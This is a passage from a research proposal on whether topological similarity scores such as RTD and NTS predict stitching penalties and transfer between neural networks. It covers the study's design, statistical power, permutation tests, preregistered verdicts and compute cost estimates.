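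$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-2)\,gh/2}$$

independent ones.

| Networks | Pairs | Worth, if g and h are 0.5 | Worth, if g and h are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 23 | 9 |
| 27 | 351 | 85 | 26 |
| 86 | 3,655 | 318 | 85 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 374 | 99 |

One hundred networks are therefore enough even in the worst case. With ten networks, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would be only about 52%, even if all 45 pairs were independent. For an 80% chance, the true correlation would have to be about 0.41, or 0.56 if g and h are both 0.5. So the near-zero correlations that Klabunde and colleagues report for RTD are weak evidence against a modest relationship in any single setting.

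With the 25 BERT models, the study can reliably detect a correlation only if it is at least about 0.32 to 0.55, depending on g and h. These models serve as a check on whether a strong result extends to language.

### What to compute, and where

The study would include six topological scores: the 1-Wasserstein distance between H0 barcodes, the same distance between H1 barcodes, RTD, RTD-lite, NTS-E and NTS-M. Including the two barcode distances would show how much the pairing contributes. The study would compare the topological scores with CKA, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, Jaccard similarity, and the multi-layer version of CKA from Khandait and Gerken.

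ResNet18 has eight residual blocks. The output of the sixth is a good place for the main comparison, since topology should predict best at middle layers, and the fourth and seventh can serve as checks. The eighth is unsuitable for task loss matching because only pooling and a linear classifier follow it. A stitch there can succeed even when the representations are not similar, as at the last hidden layer.

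Researchers should also decide in advance how to turn a grid of activations into one point per image. Joining the activations at all positions into one long row preserves the spatial arrangement, which a 1×1 stitch can't change. To compare layers in their benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues shrank each grid to 7×7 and then usually joined the positions this way.

The study would compute the similarity scores on half of the 10,000 test images and run the functional tests on the other half. This prevents an unusual batch of images from affecting both and creating a spurious correlation.

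### The functional tests

The main outcome is the stitching penalty under direct matching, taken in whichever direction it is larger. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity fitted each direct map on only 100 training images. At the sixth block, 100 images on an 8×8 grid give 6,400 equations for each output channel's 257 unknowns. But neighbouring positions in an image are alike, so 1,000 images would be safer. When two networks' grids differed in size, Balogh and Jelasity resized one to fit the other before applying the map.

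The study would use task loss matching only to confirm incompatibility, so a random sample of 250 pairs from the seed set would be enough. Researchers could start each map from the direct-matching solution and train it for 30 epochs, as Balogh and Jelasity did.

To measure transfer, researchers would train linear probes on three new tasks, such as recognising house numbers, textures and bird species. The outcome would be the difference between two networks' accuracies, averaged over the tasks. They would compute the similarity scores on images from the same tasks.

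The shared-probe test needs one property that matters to the original task and one that doesn't. The 20 broader categories would be the first. For the second, researchers could turn some images upside down and train a probe to detect which ones. The outcome is how much less accurate the shared probe is than a new probe trained on network B.

### Shuffling networks

The Mantel test is the standard name for the permutation test that shuffles whole networks. In the seed set, it relabels the 100 networks at random in the table of penalties, moving each network's whole row and column together, and leaves the table of scores alone. If K random relabellings give k correlations at least as large as the real one, then

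$$p=\frac{k+1}{K+1}$$

With 9,999 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

In the training and architecture sets, researchers should run the test once shuffling all the networks, to check whether the score tracks the penalty at all, and once shuffling only among networks with the same training or architecture, to check whether it tracks anything beyond those known differences.

A significant result could still mean only that the score identifies networks that stitch badly with every other network. To check, researchers can subtract each network's average from its row and column in both tables and run the test again. If the correlation disappears, the score can't predict which particular pairs are compatible.

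When six topological scores are tested, the best may do well by chance. Giving each score one-sixth of the 5% error rate would raise the requirement from 85 independent pairs to about 130. It is simpler to name one main score, and RTD is the best choice because it has the strongest record on the benchmark's group tests. For the other five, researchers can record the largest correlation in each relabelling and require a score's correlation to exceed 95% of those maxima.

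### What does topology add to CKA?

A score can correlate with the penalty and still add nothing to CKA. If CKA's correlation with the penalty is c, the topological score's is t, and the correlation between the two scores is q, together they explain this share of the variance:

$$R^2=\frac{c^2+t^2-2ctq}{1-q^2}$$

Suppose c is 0.5 and q is 0.8. CKA alone then explains 25% of the variance. A topological score with t = 0.4 would easily pass the Mantel test in a large study, yet the two scores together would still explain exactly 25%. With t = 0.5, they would explain 27.8%. If q were only 0.4, the same t = 0.5 would raise the total to 35.7%.

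Researchers should measure this gain on networks that played no part in fitting the prediction. They can divide the 100 networks into five groups of 20, fit the prediction on the 3,160 pairs among 80 networks, and test it on the 190 pairs among the other 20, leaving out the 1,600 pairs with one network from each set. Each group serves once as the test group. Holding out random pairs isn't enough, because most networks in the held-out pairs would also appear in the fitted ones.

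The baseline should include CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard, both networks' accuracies, and a measure of how tightly each network's classes cluster. The clustering measure is needed because of Smith and colleagues' stitches with clustered noise.

To test whether the gain could be chance, researchers can predict the topological score from the baseline, then shuffle the network labels in the table of residuals (the part of the score that the baseline fails to predict). Shuffling the raw score would also destroy its relationship with CKA, so the test would compare the real data with an unrealistic case in which the two scores are unrelated.

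### Noise and arbitrary choices

A noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything. Researchers can measure its reliability by computing it twice for every pair, on separate sets of images, and correlating the two sets of results. They can do the same for the penalty, refitting the map on new images each time. The correlation they observe is then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability of score}\times\text{reliability of penalty}}$$

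For example, if the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.32. The penalty will be hardest to measure in the seed set, where the differences are small. If the stitched network and the original differ in correctness on 10% of 5,000 images, the penalty has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. If penalties range only from 1 to 2 points, the differences between them would then be mostly noise.

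Preprocessing can reverse a result. Klabunde and colleagues included two Procrustes distances that differ only in whether they first scale both representations to the same overall size. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, the correlation between Procrustes distance and the divergence in outputs was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

The study should therefore vary these choices:

- **Sample size:** 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images. Every score should also run on the same ten samples of 500, so that no score wins just by seeing more data.
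- **Distance:** Euclidean or cosine.
- **Normalisation:** raw or standardised neurons.
- **Layer:** the fourth, sixth or seventh block.

These choices give 48 versions of each score, and about two of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Researchers should name one version in advance, such as 500 images, Euclidean distance, standardised neurons and the sixth block, and use the other 47 only to check whether the result depends on these choices.

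All the main comparisons use finished networks. To learn whether scores also predict function during training, researchers could save 20 of the new networks at five stages and correlate scores with penalties among networks at the same stage. Comparing an early version with a late one would bring back the confounding by training time that made RTD's correlation of 0.97 hard to interpret.

### Changing topology and geometry separately

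Two interventions could show whether topology itself affects stitching. Both would fine-tune copies of the same 20 trained networks on their usual task, with extra terms in the training objective.

The first would change the topology while keeping CKA nearly constant. One extra term rewards a larger RTD-lite between the copy's sixth block and the original's, up to the typical value for two separately trained networks. Another penalises the copy if its CKA with the original falls below 0.98. This should be feasible, because Wang and Hu found that CKA hardly changed when they split one cluster into several. When they made a more gradual change by adjusting one setting of UMAP, a program that draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, NTS changed smoothly with it but CKA didn't. If training can't reach the RTD-lite target without lowering CKA, that would suggest that the two are hard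 to separate in real networks.

The second intervention would change the geometry but keep the order in which clusters merge. For example, three inputs might lie on a line at 0, 10 and 20. Bending the line at the middle input until the three form an equilateral triangle leaves every merge time at 10, but the CKA between the two arrangements is 0.71. The bend also affects function, because a linear probe can separate the middle input from the other two in the triangle but not on the line.

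In a real network, researchers could train a copy until its CKA with the original falls to about 0.7, while penalising any RTD-lite between the two. They should leave out the usual division by the 0.9 quantile, because bending changes that quantile, as it did in the spiral. They can't use NTS to guide the training, but they can use it afterwards to exclude copies with an NTS-M below 0.95 on new images.

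Both interventions need a control copy that gets the same amount of fine-tuning without the extra terms. Researchers would stitch all three copies, in both directions, to five networks not used in the fine-tuning. They must fine-tune each copy's upper layers along with its lower ones, and must not judge a copy by stitching it back to its original. If they trained the lower layers against the original's frozen upper layers, that stitch would succeed by design.

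If the average penalty changes by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it with 20 starting networks. If the penalty rises when topology changes and CKA doesn't, topology matters in a way that CKA misses. If it rises when only the geometry changes, agreement in merge order isn't enough for compatibility. Neither result would be conclusive alone, because fine-tuning can also change minor directions that neither score measures.

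### Networks with known answers

Before trusting any of these results, researchers should test their methods on cases where they already know the right answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran such a test on 20 vision models. They adjusted each model with a linear map to predict which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial answers, refitted all 20 models to those answers, and checked whether the true source predicted them best. In 600 simulations for each amount of data, it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. The linear maps were partly responsible, because they changed the models' geometry and made the models harder to tell apart.

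A similar test here could use images in which five properties vary independently: colour, outline, texture, size and position. Researchers would train six small networks to classify by each property, 30 in total, and confirm on images with conflicting properties that each network uses the intended one. They would then make four versions of one layer in every network:

1. **Plain:** the original activations.
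2. **Stretched:** the activations after an invertible linear map.
3. **Padded:** the activations plus a large coordinate that the upper layers ignore.
4. **Bent:** the activations after an invertible nonlinear map that no affine map can undo.

In the stretched and bent versions, the next layer first reverses the change, so all four versions of a network give identical outputs. Affine stitches between the plain, stretched and padded versions should work perfectly, and stitches between any of these and the bent version should fail. This gives 180 pairs with known answers, half of them compatible. If direct matching misclassifies these pairs, the stitching code is faulty and the main study should wait. Otherwise, the same pairs show how often each topological score fails to distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one.

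To test mechanism as well, researchers can find the most similar of the other 29 networks for each plain network and check whether both use the same property. A random pick would match 17% of the time. They should repeat this with stitches limited to rotations, since Avitan and Golan's results suggest that a more flexible map may identify the right match less often.

### Verdicts fixed in advance

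These rules apply to RTD at the sixth block, with the direct-matching penalty as the outcome. A positive correlation means that less similar networks have higher penalties.

| Verdict | Required result |
|---|---|
| Useful predictor | Significant correlation of at least 0.3 in the seed set and one other set, and a held-out gain of at least 5 percentage points of variance over the baseline in both |
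| Useful for large differences only | The same correlation and gain in the training and architecture sets, but not in the seed set |
| Redundant | Significant correlation of at least 0.3 in the seed set, but a 95% interval for the gain that lies entirely below 5 points |
| Not a predictor | 95% intervals for the correlation that lie entirely below 0.3 in all three image sets, with reliabilities of at least 0.7 |
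| Unresolved | Anything else |

If dependence is as strong as it could be, the interval for the seed set extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. An observed correlation of 0.05 would then rule out a true correlation of 0.3, but an observed correlation of 0.15 would not.

A gain of 5 percentage points in explained variance is a lenient threshold. Suppose penalties have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the baseline explains 25% of their variance. Raising that to 30% reduces the typical prediction error only from 2.60 to 2.51 percentage points. A smaller gain would hardly help anyone decide whether to reuse a probe or a layer.

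"Useful for large differences only" is the most likely favourable verdict, because in the benchmark results RTD separated many differently trained groups but not networks that differed only in their seed. The interventions wouldn't change the verdict, but they would help explain it. For example, if RTD predicted well but changing the topology directly had no effect, that would suggest that topology and compatibility share a cause.

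### What it would cost

Klabunde and colleagues recorded how long each score took, averaged over machines and datasets of different sizes. An RTD comparison took about 14 seconds for ResNet18, 199 for VGG19 and 287 for BERT. For ResNet18, Jaccard took about 2 seconds and Procrustes a quarter of a second. The RTD total below uses their averages, and the other times below are rough assumptions.

| Work | Amount | Time for each | Total |
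|---|---|---|---|
| Train ResNet18s with labels | 90 | 1 hour | 90 GPU-hours |
| Train ResNet18s without labels | 10 | 8 hours | 80 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tune BERT models | 25 | 1 hour | 25 GPU-hours |
| Direct matching, three layers | 49,470 maps | 5 seconds | 69 GPU-hours |
| Task loss matching, three layers | 1,500 maps | 5 minutes | 125 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tune copies for the interventions | 60 | 2 hours | 120 GPU-hours |
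| Train networks with known answers | 30 | 30 minutes | 15 GPU-hours |
| RTD, three layers | 24,735 comparisons | 14 to 287 seconds | 240 hours on ordinary processors |

The GPU work would take about 520 hours, or roughly $1,000 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Transfer tests, shared probes, repeated measurements and failed runs could easily double that. Task loss matching on every pair would add thousands of GPU-hours, which is another reason to use it only on a sample of pairs.

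The architecture set is the obvious place to start, because all 50 of its networks are already public. Computing its direct-matching stitches would take about 10 GPU-hours, and computing its RTD scores about 90 hours on CPUs.
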